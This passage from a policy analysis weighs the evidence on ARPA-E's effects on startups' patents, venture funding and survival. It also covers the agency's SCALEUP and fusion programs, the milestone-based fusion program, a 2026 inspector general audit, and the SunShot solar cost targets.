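Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, published in 2020, looked for the next best thing. They gathered data on 1,287 US "cleantech" companies, meaning ones that offer a lower environmental impact than existing products, all founded between 2005 and 2010. They sorted the companies into four groups:

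- 25 startups that won ARPA-E awards in 2010,
- startups that ARPA-E rejected that year but publicly encouraged,
- startups that won money that year from the department's renewables office, the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy, and
- other cleantech startups, with no known ARPA-E application and no money from the renewables office.

These groups differed before ARPA-E spent anything. Of the 25 winners, 56 percent already had venture capital and 56 percent had already filed a patent. Among the rejected applicants, 18 percent had venture capital and 38 percent had a patent. The winners also worked in different fields from cleantech startups as a whole. Nine of the 25 were in energy storage, which accounted for 6 percent of all the cleantech startups, and one was in solar power, which accounted for a fifth.

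After 2010, 80 percent of the ARPA-E startups filed at least one successful patent application, a higher share than in any other group. To see how much of this lead reflected their head start, the researchers used Poisson regression, a standard method for data that consist of counts. In simplified form, their model was

expected patents = e^(0.7A + other terms)

where A is 1 for a company with an ARPA-E award and 0 for any other. The other terms cover the company's age, its branch of cleantech, its earlier patents and its earlier venture capital. If two companies are alike in all these respects, their other terms are equal, and the ratio of their expected patents is e^0.7, or about 2. An ARPA-E startup therefore filed patents at about twice the rate of a similar company.

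A simpler comparison would have overstated the advantage. When the researchers accounted only for age and branch, the coefficient was 1.39, which means a roughly fourfold advantage (e^1.39 ≈ 4). Accounting for earlier patents and venture capital as well reduced it to twofold, so much of the apparent effect had come from choosing companies that were already strong. The remaining advantage could still reflect some selection, because program directors know things about applicants that no database records, such as how good the team's idea is.

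As a check, the researchers compared the ARPA-E startups only with similar companies. They grouped all the companies by sector, founding period (one of three two-year periods), whether they had any patent before 2010 and whether they had any venture capital, then discarded groups that did not contain both ARPA-E startups and others. A battery company founded in 2007 with a patent but no venture capital, for example, would be compared only with battery companies from the same period that matched on both.

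Matching left 238 companies, including 23 of the 25 from ARPA-E. The ARPA-E companies' advantage in patenting was again roughly twofold, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 3.2. The bins are rather coarse, since a company with one patent counts the same as one with ten, but the regression on the matched companies also adjusts for the number of patents.

Rejected applicants patented no more than other cleantech startups, so ARPA-E was not merely attracting unusually inventive applicants. Startups funded by the renewables office showed no advantage either, which suggests that public money alone did not produce the ARPA-E startups' advantage. The remaining explanations are that program directors chose well, that ARPA-E's awards worked better than the renewables office's, or both.

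Howell's results are a reason to be careful with the comparison to the renewables office. Howell compared SBIR applicants on either side of the cutoff and found that the grants increased invention. But when Goldstein and colleagues also compared cleantech startups with SBIR grants to other cleantech startups, those with grants patented at about half the rate. The most likely explanation is that SBIR attracts firms that patent less to begin with. A similar difference between firms could be hiding a benefit from the renewables office's awards.

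### Investment, sales of companies and survival

ARPA-E hopes its awards will reduce a technology's risk enough for private investors to take over. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also compared ARPA-E startups with other cleantech startups on how much venture capital they raised from 2011 to 2017, whether they were still in business at the end of 2019, and whether they had been acquired or gone public. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

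With only 25 ARPA-E startups, the test was weak. In the matched sample, they raised an estimated 1.9 times as much venture capital as similar companies, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 5.1. The true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 30 percent less to five times as much, so the test can't rule out a doubling, which was the size of the effect on patents.

The renewables office's startups raised about 1.8 times as much venture capital as other cleantech startups. This estimate is slightly smaller than ARPA-E's, but it was statistically significant because it was more precise. The lack of significance in ARPA-E's result is therefore weak evidence that its startups had no advantage in raising venture capital. The researchers call their venture capital result tentative, yet they also conclude that ARPA-E "was not able to fully address" the valley of death, the stage between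 a working prototype and commercial revenue. That conclusion is a little stronger than the wide interval around ARPA-E's estimate supports.

The startups ARPA-E funded did much better than the applicants it rejected. Rejected companies were less likely to survive and less likely to be bought or go public, and in the matched sample they raised only about a tenth as much venture capital as other cleantech startups.

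ARPA-E's winners did better than the rejected applicants but not better than other companies, possibly because ARPA-E attracts companies with risky, expensive plans, which investors tend to avoid. If so, the rejected applicants would show how such companies normally fare, and the awards would have raised the winners to the average. Goldstein and colleagues lean toward this explanation, pointing out that ARPA-E had encouraged the rejected applicants, that the comparison adjusts for earlier patents and funding, and that program directors favor uncertain proposals over safe ones.

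The other explanation is that program directors picked the applicants with better prospects. This probably accounts for a good part of the gap. Taken together, the estimates for the two groups imply that winners raised around 18 times as much venture capital as comparable losers, and awards of a few million dollars are unlikely to explain all of that difference.

The rejected group may also have been weaker than it looked. ARPA-E published its list of encouraged applicants to help them find partners, and a team had to agree to appear on it. The list held 100 projects, about 18 percent of the applications the agency had turned down. A company with plenty of investors had less need to advertise itself this way, so the list may have attracted companies that were struggling to raise money.

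*ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (Physics Today, 2020) reports objections to the study from several people connected with ARPA-E. The agency complained that the study left out companies that grew out of university research after an award. One such company, QuantumScape, a battery company that began as an ARPA-E project at Stanford, was about to go public at an expected value of $3.3 billion. Goldstein replied that the study covered only companies that already existed when they won their awards, in order to compare "apples to apples".

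The study cannot measure ARPA-E's whole effect on new companies if it leaves out the ones its university projects created. But adding QuantumScape to ARPA-E's group would be unfair unless the other groups also included their spinouts, including those from university research that other funders supported. Nobody could have listed the right comparison companies in 2010, because they did not exist yet. It might be better to follow university projects instead of companies and count the businesses that came out of each funder's awards.

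David Danielson, ARPA-E's first program director, raised a more damaging objection. He said that he had found another $230 million in venture capital that the ARPA-E startups had raised by 2017, on top of the $984 million in the study. The same databases may have missed money for the comparison companies as well, in which case the ratio between the groups might hardly change. (Danielson by then worked for Breakthrough Energy Ventures, which had invested in ten ARPA-E startups. He also counted more failures among them than the study did.)

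He also doubted one of the study's measures of success. The study treated the sale of a startup as equivalent to going public, and also counted it as survival. In his experience, such a sale is more often than not a sign of failure, with the buyer paying far less than the company had spent on its technology.

### ITIF's investment analysis

*ARPA-E* (2017), published three years earlier by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, was more favorable. It found that companies with ARPA-E funding raised more private capital than other clean energy startups and were especially likely to be among the top 10 percent of fundraisers. The think tank offered the analysis as a rebuttal to the first Trump administration, which had proposed closing the agency on the grounds that private investors could do its job better.

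ITIF built its data from 1,987 private investments in 919 companies since 2000, so every company had attracted investors at least once. The 2020 study, by contrast, included startups that never raised venture capital. It also showed that ARPA-E preferred companies that already had investors, and such companies would probably have raised more than average without ARPA-E's help. ITIF's result is good evidence that ARPA-E's companies were attractive to investors, but weaker evidence that the awards made them more attractive.

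The finding about the top 10 percent still deserves some attention, because the rare, large successes that ARPA-E wants would show up at the top of the distribution before they moved the average of a small sample. But a study of 25 companies can easily miss such an effect, or find one that depends on a single lucky company.

Other evidence also suggests that private money would not simply have replaced ARPA-E's. Goldstein and colleagues quote interviews by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Investment firms told the auditors that they generally did not fund projects relying on unproven technologies. One public company said it required a return of at least 20 percent a year, which ARPA-E's projects could not promise. The interviews support the view that ARPA-E funded work that private investors would not have funded, but they don't measure how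 much, because they only record what people said investors would have done, and some of those people benefited from the awards.

The value of selecting companies well depends on whether they could have paid for the same research without an award. If they could have, the awards are wasted, even if program directors are good at spotting inventive companies. If their investors would pay only for less risky work, good selection is part of what makes the money useful. More than half of the 2010 winners already had venture capital, but the data don't show whether it would have paid for the projects that ARPA-E funded.

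### Papers as well as patents

ARPA-E funds universities as well as startups. *Simultaneous pursuit of discovery and invention in the US Department of Energy* (Goldstein and Narayanamurti, 2018) covers both, using data on nearly 4,000 awards from across the department between 2010 and 2015. Goldstein and Narayanamurti suspected that much energy research mixes basic and applied work, and would do better in an agency that doesn't follow the department's division between the two.

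Goldstein and Narayanamurti counted the papers and patents that came out of each award. They found that ARPA-E awards had at least five times higher odds of producing both a paper and a patent than similar awards elsewhere in the Department of Energy. The average ARPA-E project produced 2.42 papers and 0.52 patents, according to a 2018 note by ITIF.

ITIF's note describes the projects as five times more likely to produce both, which is not quite the same as five times the odds. If 5 percent of comparable awards had produced both, five times the odds would mean that about 21 percent of the projects did, or roughly four times the likelihood. The difference between the two measures shrinks as the outcome becomes rarer.

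Counting projects that produced both a paper and a patent also favors ARPA-E. The Office of Science mainly funds research that leads to papers, and the renewables office mainly funds product development, so neither has much reason to produce both. It would be more impressive if ARPA-E matched each office at its own specialty.

There is some evidence that ARPA-E produced more patents for its funding than the Department of Energy's renewables office. In the National Academies' 2017 assessment, 13 percent of ARPA-E's awards had led to a patent, compared with 5 percent of the renewables office's. ARPA-E spent $8.2 million per patent and the renewables office spent $28.4 million, though the renewables office also supports technologies at later stages, where teams do more building and less inventing. ARPA-E's awards were about 60 percent more likely to lead to a paper than those of the department's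 Office of Science. That difference disappeared once the committee adjusted for other characteristics of the awards, and the two were then about equal in number of papers, journal quality and citations.

This is a respectable result for an agency whose purpose is not to produce papers. The ARPA model's milestones and commercial plans could crowd out publishable science, but by this measure they apparently did not at ARPA-E.

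### How much patents can show

Evaluators use patents because they are public, dated and easy to count. Patents also appear within a few years, while a cheaper battery may take decades. Goldstein told Federal News Network that patenting was a proxy, and that the goal of research is to create knowledge, only some of which ends up in patents.

A company can also file more patents without inventing more. Norman Augustine, who chaired the committee that proposed ARPA-E, told Physics Today that some places file four or five patents where one would do, because a higher count looks better to a boss or funder. Some large companies file few because a patent reveals their line of research to competitors. Augustine preferred to count new companies and industry investment, which are closer to ARPA-E's goals but just as hard to credit to the agency.

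Patent padding is a particular concern with ARPA-E because the agency celebrates its patent count and its program directors can cut a team's funding. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that program directors could raise the count just by encouraging teams to file. If they did, part of the doubling is an effect of ARPA-E's involvement but has little to do with better technology.

Weighting patents by citations helps somewhat, because other inventors have less reason to cite a padded patent. The ARPA-E startups kept their advantage under this weighting. But even a highly cited patent may describe something that nobody can make cheaply. Neither these counts nor Howell's analysis separates patents that came from the funded project from others the company filed in the same period.

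Augustine ideally wanted to measure how much carbon ARPA-E had kept out of the atmosphere, but he thought this was probably impossible to work out. Price and colleagues likewise say that long-run commercialization and the benefits that spread to other firms are hard to track.

The follow-up period was short for every measure. The 2020 study counted patents filed up to 2014 and venture capital up to 2017, only seven years after the awards. Investors had also pulled out of clean energy after heavy losses on companies they backed before 2009. This affected the comparison companies too, so it does not obviously bias the results against ARPA-E, but it would have made any fundraising advantage harder to detect. Investor interest in the sector had grown again by 2020.

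But defenders of ARPA-E cannot rely on this argument forever. The agency has been making awards for 17 years, and many of its early projects have had time to reach the market or fail. Repeating the 2020 study with awards from several years and investment data up to the present would answer much of the criticism from both sides.

### The 2026 review

The National Academies' second review of ARPA-E, which Congress requested in the Energy Act of 2020, could draw on a longer record than the first. The National Academies (2026) asked the committee to identify the benefits attributable to ARPA-E, as far as the data allowed, including effects on other researchers and on users of the technologies. Lowry reports that the committee found that companies with ARPA-E awards had increases in both patents and follow-on funding in later years, compared with applicants the agency did not select.

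The 2026 finding agrees with the 2020 study, but it compares ARPA-E's winners with rejected applicants, the comparison in which ARPA-E had already looked best. Rejected applicants did so badly in the earlier data that winners could beat them by a wide margin without outperforming other cleantech companies. The 2026 finding makes it more likely that the patenting advantage is real and lasting, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the awards or the program directors' choices caused the extra funding.

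To look for effects on companies that never had an award, the committee also measured what it called field crowding, the extent to which later patents cluster around the technologies that ARPA-E's teams had worked on. *ARPA-E* (2026), a paper from the conservative energy policy group C3 Solutions, reports that about 40 percent of awards were followed by significant crowding and just over half by no significant change.

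Grist, an environmental news site, describes this as awards drawing other companies in by proving that a technology is feasible. That may well have happened, but program directors deliberately look for areas where few others are working, and others would have entered some of those areas anyway. Battery patents, for example, would surely have multiplied after 2010 even if ARPA-E had never run a battery program. As with individual companies, it is hard to separate the effect of ARPA-E's funding on a field from the effect of how it chose the field.

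If ARPA-E caused even part of the crowding, comparisons between companies will tend to understate what the agency achieves. A startup that copies or builds on an ARPA-E project counts as an "other cleantech" company, so its success narrows the measured gap between the companies ARPA-E funded and the others.

### Running totals

ARPA-E and its supporters more often quote simple totals. The table shows how they have grown.

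| Date and source | Awards | Companies formed | Patents | Private follow-on funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017, ITIF | $1.5 billion | 56 | not given | $1.8 billion |
| January 2024, ARPA-E | $3.68 billion | 150 | 1,073 | $11.8 billion |
| March 2026, AAU | $4.21 billion | 173 | 1,240 | $15.2 billion |
| September 2026, C3 Solutions | $4.3 billion | 181 | not given | nearly $20 billion |

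The 2024 figures come from ARPA-E's *The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy Overview* (2024). The March 2026 figures come from a summary by the Association of American Universities (AAU, 2026), whose members receive some of the money.

News reports on the National Academies' review gave two different totals for later funding. *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) reports $15.2 billion from private equity investors and counts 173 companies. The universities give the same count of companies and the same amount for all private follow-on capital, so both sources probably used the same tally. Grist reports more than $20 billion in "additional funding" and more than 1,400 patents, but does not say that all the money was private. Its total may be higher partly because it includes public money and partly because it has a later cutoff date.

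ARPA-E's definitions have been loose too. In its 2024 overview, the agency describes the $11.8 billion as private money in one sentence and as "government and private-sector funding" in the next.

Whichever total is right, it does not measure ARPA-E's effect. C3 Solutions notes that private follow-on funding is more than four times what the agency has spent, but the ratio would be the same if every company had raised that money without an award. The funding is also concentrated in 293 of more than 1,750 projects, or about one in six. One of the best-known recipients, the geothermal company Fervo, received $1.2 million from ARPA-E for underground sensing and developed much of its core drilling technology with private capital.

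The ratio has risen from about 1.2 in 2017 to more than 4 in 2026. Companies from ARPA-E's early programs have had longer to raise money, and building a factory takes far more money than building a prototype, so the increase does not mean that the agency has become better at choosing projects. The ratio will probably keep rising for some years even if the agency's new awards are no better than its old ones.

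In 2020, Danielson told Physics Today that three companies from ARPA-E projects were together worth $8.5 billion, about 2.5 times everything the agency had spent, and that this was loosely equivalent to a 19 percent annual return on taxpayers' money. But private investors had also put large sums into those companies, so any estimate of ARPA-E's return would have to exclude the value that their money created.

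## Getting from a funded prototype to the market

ARPA-E depends on private investors to bring the technologies it funds to market. Its awards usually end with a prototype at best, and a factory to make the product can cost hundreds of times as much as the award.

### Why energy prototypes get stuck

DARPA often has a ready customer because its parent department buys weapons. If a prototype works, one of the armed services can pay to finish the technology and then order it in quantity. In the 1970s, for example, DARPA funded an experimental stealth aircraft that led to the F-117, a stealth attack plane bought by the Air Force. The services turn down many of DARPA's inventions, but the ones they want don't have to attract private investment first.

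The Department of Energy buys very little of what ARPA-E's teams invent. The teams' customers are mostly utilities, manufacturers and drivers, who already have products that work. An air force may pay a great deal for a stealth aircraft, but most buyers of electricity don't care how a power plant works, so a new kind of plant has to compete with old ones on price. A new kind of plant is seldom cheap until someone has built it at full size, often more than once.

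Venture capital is a poor fit for bringing energy prototypes to market. Arunava Majumdar, ARPA-E's first director, told Physics Today that investors can make six times their money in five years from software. That is a return of about 43 percent a year. An energy company that took 15 years to pay off would have to return 216 times the original investment to match that rate.

Lenders who finance ordinary power plants have much more money than venture capital firms, but they generally want a technology that has already worked at full size. A company can therefore be too slow for venture capital and too unproven for a bank. Good research alone does not get a company across this funding gap, known as the valley of death.

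Government money doesn't always get a company to market. Physics Today reported that, of five government-backed projects to demonstrate carbon capture at fossil-fuel plants, only the smallest succeeded. By contrast, five large solar plants that companies built with $4.6 billion in federal loan guarantees were all still running in 2020. Solar had benefited from decades of research funding, tax credits and consistent policy, while carbon capture had suffered from technical problems, cost overruns and unreliable support.

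Majumdar said that taking prototypes to market was never ARPA-E's job. He wanted the government to create customers by taxing carbon, requiring clean electricity or buying low-carbon products itself. ARPA-E can't do any of these things, but it can offer advice and, since 2019, has offered larger awards for scaling up.

### Technology-to-market advice

Each of ARPA-E's focused programs has a technology-to-market advisor, who works with the program director on the commercial side. The advisor helps every team with its required plan for getting its technology to market. In the long term, the team needs to know what its product would cost and who might buy it. More urgently, it needs someone to pay for the next stage when the award runs out.

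Hsu, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective of the ARPA-E BETHE-GAMOW-Era Fusion Programs and Project Cohorts*, describe this work in the agency's fusion programs, which they helped run. The advisors coached teams on their pitches, introduced them to investors, and gave a few teams money to set up companies. ARPA-E staff spoke to about 100 investors, including venture capitalists, university endowments and state pension funds, to learn what would persuade them to back fusion. When this effort began, around 2019, many investors did not answer the staff's emails.

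One of ARPA-E's mantras is "if it works, will it matter?" To help answer that question for fusion, the agency paid a firm called Woodruff Scientific to model the cost of different power plant designs. The estimates are very uncertain, but they show which parts account for most of the cost, and therefore which research might help most. Agency staff also studied possible early markets and advised fusion companies to start where electricity is expensive. They warned that industrial heat and hydrogen would be difficult markets unless fusion electricity cost less than $50 per megawatt-hour.

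This advice costs little compared with the research, and some teams of scientists would probably never have met an investor without it. But it is hard to say how much the advice helps, because the studies of ARPA-E's startups do not separate its effect from that of the funding.

### SCALEUP

Many teams with a good plan and a working prototype could not raise enough money to build at a larger scale. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) explains that ARPA-E decided some technologies needed testing at a scale investors would find meaningful. ARPA-E ran its first SCALEUP competition in 2019 and further rounds in 2021 and 2023.

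A SCALEUP project might build a bigger version of a battery that had worked in the laboratory, connect it to other equipment, run it long enough to see how it ages, and show that a factory could make it reliably. ARPA-E's *Seeding Critical Advances for Leading Energy Technologies with Untapped Potential 2023* (2023) set the rules for the third round. Applicants had to build on an invention or software from an earlier ARPA-E award, but they did not need to have won that award. A company that had licensed the invention could also apply. Universities and national laboratories could join a team but not lead one, because ARPA-E wanted the leader to be a business with a reason to raise more money.

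Each applicant also needed a commercialization partner, preferably one that understood what the eventual customers wanted. A committed outside investor was optional but counted in an applicant's favor. Awards ranged from $5 million to $20 million, with about $100 million available in total. Companies had to cover 20 to 33.3 percent of the costs, but only after roughly the first year, which gave them time to find the money.

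In October 2024 ARPA-E opened SCALEUP Ready, which takes applications continuously until September 2029. ARPA-E's *Seeding Critical Advances for Leading Energy Technologies with Untapped Potential (SCALEUP) Ready* keeps the same range of award sizes. According to Empower Innovation's copy of the call, an applicant must have a prototype that works in a controlled environment and have at least filed for a US patent on the invention. Companies can no longer apply without partners, and they again pay none of the costs for about the first year.

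Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *DOE to award $100 million in grants amid science funding cuts* that SCALEUP Ready received $50 million for each of fiscal years 2025 and 2026. In April 2026, Lithios, which is trying to extract lithium from low-grade brines, and Deep Isolation, which makes canisters for nuclear waste, won a combined $40 million, equivalent to 80 percent of one year's allocation. Awards are capped at $20 million, so both companies must have received the maximum.

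The National Academies' 2026 review put SCALEUP's budget at roughly $40 million a year and urged Congress to raise it to $120 million, on top of the agency's existing budget. According to Lowry's summary, the committee recommended the increase because energy companies have few other sources of funding at this stage. At current award sizes, $120 million would fund 6 to 24 awards a year, up from 2 to 8.

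A shortage of other funders is a good argument that SCALEUP's money is additional, but it doesn't show that companies with SCALEUP awards succeed more often. One committee member, Héctor Abruña, also had an interest in the question. According to the National Academies, he advises a firm that invests in early-stage clean energy companies, some of which have ARPA-E funding. The National Academies appointed him partly because he knew what such companies need to attract investors.

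### Fusion after ARPA-E

Fusion is an extreme case of the valley of death. A fusion power plant would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, and even a prototype could cost billions of dollars. Between 2018 and 2022, ARPA-E began 47 fusion projects with about $108 million in federal funding, some of it from the Office of Science.

The largest program, BETHE, spent $48 million on 18 projects. It looked for designs that might lead to a demonstration plant costing less than $2 billion. For teams developing whole designs, ARPA-E set seven successive milestones, from a theoretical analysis to a plasma (the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion happens) close to the conditions a power plant would need. Each team started from the furthest milestone anyone had reached with its design and promised to reach a later one. The agency would pay at most $1 million for the theoretical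 work and up to $10 million for some of the later experiments.

ARPA-E wanted at least two or three of the cheaper designs to reach about 10 million degrees for the first time. By 2025, one company, Zap Energy, had done so, and a machine at the University of Wisconsin that might do the same had recently started operating.

The agency also paid national laboratories to build portable instruments and take them to the companies' machines. Such instruments can cost as much as the experiment they measure, so a young company could rarely afford its own. Teams from Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos measured Zap's plasma and published the results. This gave investors who could not judge a fusion experiment themselves more reliable evidence than the company's own claims.

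By May 2025, companies from these projects had raised more than $500 million in equity, according to Hsu and colleagues. The table shows the five companies that raised nearly all of it and one that raised nothing.

| Company | Origin | Federal project funding | Equity raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zap Energy | University of Washington | under $15 million | over $330 million |
| Type One Energy | University of Wisconsin | $1.2 million | $87 million |
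| Realta Fusion | University of Wisconsin | $10.3 million | $45 million |
| Acceleron Fusion | NK Labs | $2.0 million | $24 million |
| Thea Energy | Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory | $3.3 million | $20 million |
| PolyKrom Fusion | University of Rochester | part of $6.1 million | none |

Zap alone raised about two thirds of the total. The figure sensibly leaves out Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), the best-funded fusion company, which was already raising large sums when ARPA-E gave it $2.9 million. PolyKrom failed to raise money partly because of a disagreement with the university it came from.

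Thea shows why ARPA-E lets teams change course. The researchers originally planned to build part of a fusion machine from neodymium permanent magnets, but the price of neodymium more than tripled between 2019 and 2022. They switched to superconducting coils, decided that these were better anyway, and founded a company around them. Hsu and colleagues reasonably count the project as a success, even though the team never built what it had promised.

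It is harder to say how much of the $500 million was raised because of ARPA-E's support. Investors were becoming more interested in fusion generally, and nobody has compared these companies with similar ones that ARPA-E didn't fund. Hsu, who directed the programs, now works for a venture capital firm and has financial interests in some fusion companies.

A companion program called GAMOW put $30 million into materials and components. Many of its teams were ready to test their work on a fusion machine but could not find one. The operators of publicly funded machines had other priorities, and most private machines were not yet powerful enough for a useful test. The teams lacked customers as well as money, because the companies that would buy their components had not yet built anything to put them in.

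In April 2026, ARPA-E promised another $135 million for fusion over 18 months, about as much as it had spent on the field since 2014, according to Nuclear News' *ARPA-E commits $135 million for fusion commercialization* (2026).

### Paying only for results

Five companies that took part in BETHE or grew out of it later joined the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program, which the department's Office of Science runs. The program pays a company only after it reaches a milestone. Congress authorized it in 2020, after the fusion industry lobbied for a version of the NASA program that had helped SpaceX and others develop rockets.

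*Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (Hsu, Wurzel and Subramanian, 2026) explains how the program works. Its three authors worked on the program while at the department.

1. A company proposes milestones, with an estimated cost and a requested payment for each. Some are technical, while others are commercial, such as applying for a license or showing that it has enough money in the bank.
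2. Department staff negotiate the criteria. They might ask what performance a magnet has to reach, for instance, instead of accepting a promise to build and test one.
3. The company raises the money and does the work.
4. Outside experts check the result, and the department makes a fixed payment if the company has met the milestone.

The payment must be less than half of what the milestone costs. Because the payment is fixed in advance, the department does not need to audit the company's spending line by line.

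A company that spends $10 million on a milestone for which the department has promised $4 million pays $6 million if it succeeds and $10 million if it fails. Under an ordinary ARPA-E award with a 20 percent cost share, it would pay $2 million in either case. Milestone payments protect taxpayers from paying for failure, but they only help companies that can raise the money first. They would not have paid for Thea's researchers to discover that their original plan was too expensive.

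The department chose eight companies in May 2023. By September 2026 it had committed $115 million to them and paid out $36.5 million. Since their selection, the eight had raised more than $25 of private money for every federal dollar committed, or more than $7 excluding CFS. Hsu and colleagues admit that they cannot show the program caused this. CFS had already raised more than $2 billion when it joined.

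The ratio is also high partly because the department has spent so little. If it had committed twice as much and private investment had stayed the same, the ratio would have been half as large. Hsu and colleagues similarly argue that the leading companies now need hundreds of millions of federal dollars each, though two of the three have financial interests in such companies.

The evidence that companies value the department's expert reviews is better. Some fusion companies asked to join without payment, just to have the department check their milestones. They presumably expected a favorable review to impress investors, since joining meant extra paperwork. Staff considered offering unpaid participation to the two applicants who had narrowly missed selection, but could not get approval.

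The program has been slow, though. It took a year to agree on contracts, including a six-month stalemate that ended only when the Secretary of Energy's office stepped in. The department's contracting staff had started from terms, including rights over inventions, that were designed for projects the government mostly pays for. The companies objected because they were paying for most of the work. Even after the department relaxed its terms, many companies dropped or narrowed technical milestones to keep their inventions out of the agreement, so the program supported less of the difficult research it was supposed to speed up.

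Reviews and payments often took months. Several companies complained that reviewers asked open-ended questions that went well beyond the agreed criteria. More than two years after signing, the companies were still finishing work planned for the first 18 months.

### Fervo and Natron

Grist calls the geothermal company Fervo the most notable of ARPA-E's recent successes. Fervo drills deep wells and uses the earth's heat to generate electricity around the clock. It went public in 2026 after several successful demonstrations and has been making deals with Google to power data centers in Nevada.

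ARPA-E supported Fervo early, from 2019 according to Grist or 2021 according to AAU, which also mentions help from Stanford and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. But ARPA-E's award was only $1.2 million, and private money paid for much of the drilling technology. Data centers also gave Fervo something closer to DARPA's military buyer, because they need large amounts of constant power and some of their owners want it to be clean. ARPA-E can fairly claim to have spotted Fervo and paid for a useful piece of its technology, but crediting the agency with the whole company would overstate its role.

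The same goes for X-energy, a developer of small nuclear reactors that Grist also lists as a success. Hsu and colleagues report that the Department of Energy has committed up to about $2 billion to the company through a separate program for demonstrating reactors.

Natron Energy received much more money from ARPA-E than Fervo did but fared much worse. It made sodium-ion batteries, which need no lithium, and won $19.9 million in the first round of SCALEUP awards in 2020. In 2024 it announced a $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina. Natron could not find investors for the factory and closed in 2025.

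Grist blames Donald Trump's reelection, which made investors less interested in electric vehicles. That may be part of the explanation. Chinese manufacturing had also greatly lowered the price of lithium-ion batteries, which probably made any new kind of battery harder to sell.

Natron's closure shows the limits of SCALEUP, whose awards are meant to give investors enough confidence to pay for the next stage. Tripling the program's budget would help more companies reach the point where Natron failed, but would not necessarily get them past it. The closure does not show that Natron's batteries were bad or that ARPA-E was wrong to back them, and the agency should get only part of the blame if it gets only part of the credit for Fervo.

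Failures like Natron's closure are easy to miss in the agency's totals. AAU's figure of more than $22.3 billion is the combined value of only the 36 companies that investors have sold or taken public.

### A manufacturing rule attached to research money

ARPA-E also requires award recipients to manufacture products substantially in the United States if they come from inventions made under the award. The agency worries that foreign competitors will otherwise pick up technologies that American taxpayers funded, particularly ones that stall for lack of money.

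The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (June 2026) examined how well ARPA-E enforces this rule. Recipients must tell the agency about each invention and then decide within two years whether to keep ownership. If they keep it, they must report every year for at least ten years on how they are using the invention. ARPA-E can withhold money from recipients who break the rules, and they may lose their rights to the invention.

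The auditors looked at 20 awards and found no record of a site visit for nine, although the agency's guidance calls for at least two visits a year. ARPA-E said it had visited two of the nine but could not produce the paperwork. It had not visited the other seven, for reasons that included the pandemic and the 2019 government shutdown. The agency also did not check what recipients reported about their inventions. Some or all of the annual reports were missing for 6 of the 62 inventions in the sample.

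The auditors chose the awards by judgment instead of at random, so these rates may not hold for the agency as a whole. They found no hidden inventions. ARPA-E accepted the recommendations and has rewritten its site-visit policy to specify when a virtual meeting is enough. But program directors use site visits to judge whether a project is working, so the missing visits suggest that the agency has not always managed projects as closely as its policy requires.

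The ARPA model is poorly suited to enforcing a rule like this. Most manufacturing begins after an award has ended, sometimes years later, and by then the program director who knew the team has usually left. An agency that wants to monitor inventions for ten years needs some permanent staff and good records, even if short terms are useful for choosing projects.

The rule can also conflict with getting a technology to market. The manufacturer a startup finally finds may be abroad, and fusion companies hope to build plants all over the world. In the milestone program, which has a similar rule, the companies negotiated a compromise. They can request a waiver by showing that manufacturing in the United States is not commercially feasible, and the waiver takes effect automatically if the department does not object within 45 days.

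## Setting a research mission by a numerical target: the SunShot Initiative

New energy technologies mostly have to compete on price, so the Department of Energy tried organizing its solar research around a price target. In February 2011 it launched the SunShot Initiative, which aimed to cut the total cost of solar energy by 75 percent by the end of the decade. According to *The SunShot Initiative*, the department's short history of the program, that cut would mean a large solar plant cost about $1 per watt to build and produced electricity for about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, cheap enough to compete without subsidies. The industry reached 6 cents in 2017, three years early, but SunShot probably deserves only a small part of the credit.

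Cost per kilowatt-hour is a target for an outcome customers care about. Governments often set targets for inputs, such as how much to spend on research, and they can meet those without making solar power cheaper. Funders also set technical milestones. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Revitalizing American Competitiveness in Solar Technologies*, a set of slides from the SunShot team, includes a plan to demonstrate a solar cell that converts 25 percent of sunlight into electricity by 2015. But a team could have built that cell and found that it cost too much to sell. An outcome target prevents funders from counting such results as success, but meeting it depends on many things they don't control.

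### Dividing up a dollar per watt

*$1/W Photovoltaic Systems* (2010), a discussion paper by ARPA-E and the U.S. Department of Energy's renewables office, set out the idea of cutting the cost of large solar plants to $1 per watt of capacity. The paper, written for a workshop that August, estimated that such a plant cost $3.40 per watt and would still cost $2.20 in 2016 without a new department program. Its preliminary modeling suggested that at $1 per watt, solar would supply 14 percent of US electricity by 2030 instead of 1 percent.

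The staff also considered how to run such a program. One option was to copy SEMATECH, a consortium in which chipmakers and DARPA had shared research costs, but solar companies worried about sharing manufacturing methods central to their business. Another was to use the department's research Hubs, but these were not managed to hit a hard price target by a fixed date. In the end, SunShot ran across the renewables office, ARPA-E and the Office of Science, as its director explained in the U.S. Department of Energy's *SunShot Vision Study* (2012).

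The study set separate 2020 targets for homes, commercial buildings and utilities, and divided each target among the parts of a solar power system. The table gives them in 2010 dollars per watt.

| | Homes | Commercial | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in 2010 | $6.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| Target for 2020 | $1.50 | $1.25 | $1.00 |
| of which modules | $0.54 | $0.52 | $0.50 |
| of which power electronics | $0.12 | $0.11 | $0.10 |
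| of which installation and everything else | $0.84 | $0.62 | $0.40 |

Modules are the solar panels. Power electronics convert the panels' direct current into the grid's alternating current. "Everything else" includes mounting frames, wiring, and "soft costs" such as permits, sales and paperwork.

Each part had its own programs. ARPA-E's Solar ADEPT worked on power electronics. BOS-X, short for "extreme balance of system", targeted mounting hardware and wiring, and the Rooftop Solar Challenge targeted soft costs. F-PACE and several others aimed to make cells more efficient, while SUNPATH helped companies pay for their first commercial-scale factories.

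The SunShot team also proposed a $5 million prize for the first group to install about 1,000 home systems at $2 per watt without subsidies. Home systems in Germany already sold for about $2.44 per watt, less than half the American price. German and American installers could buy the same panels, so soft costs must have accounted for much of the difference.

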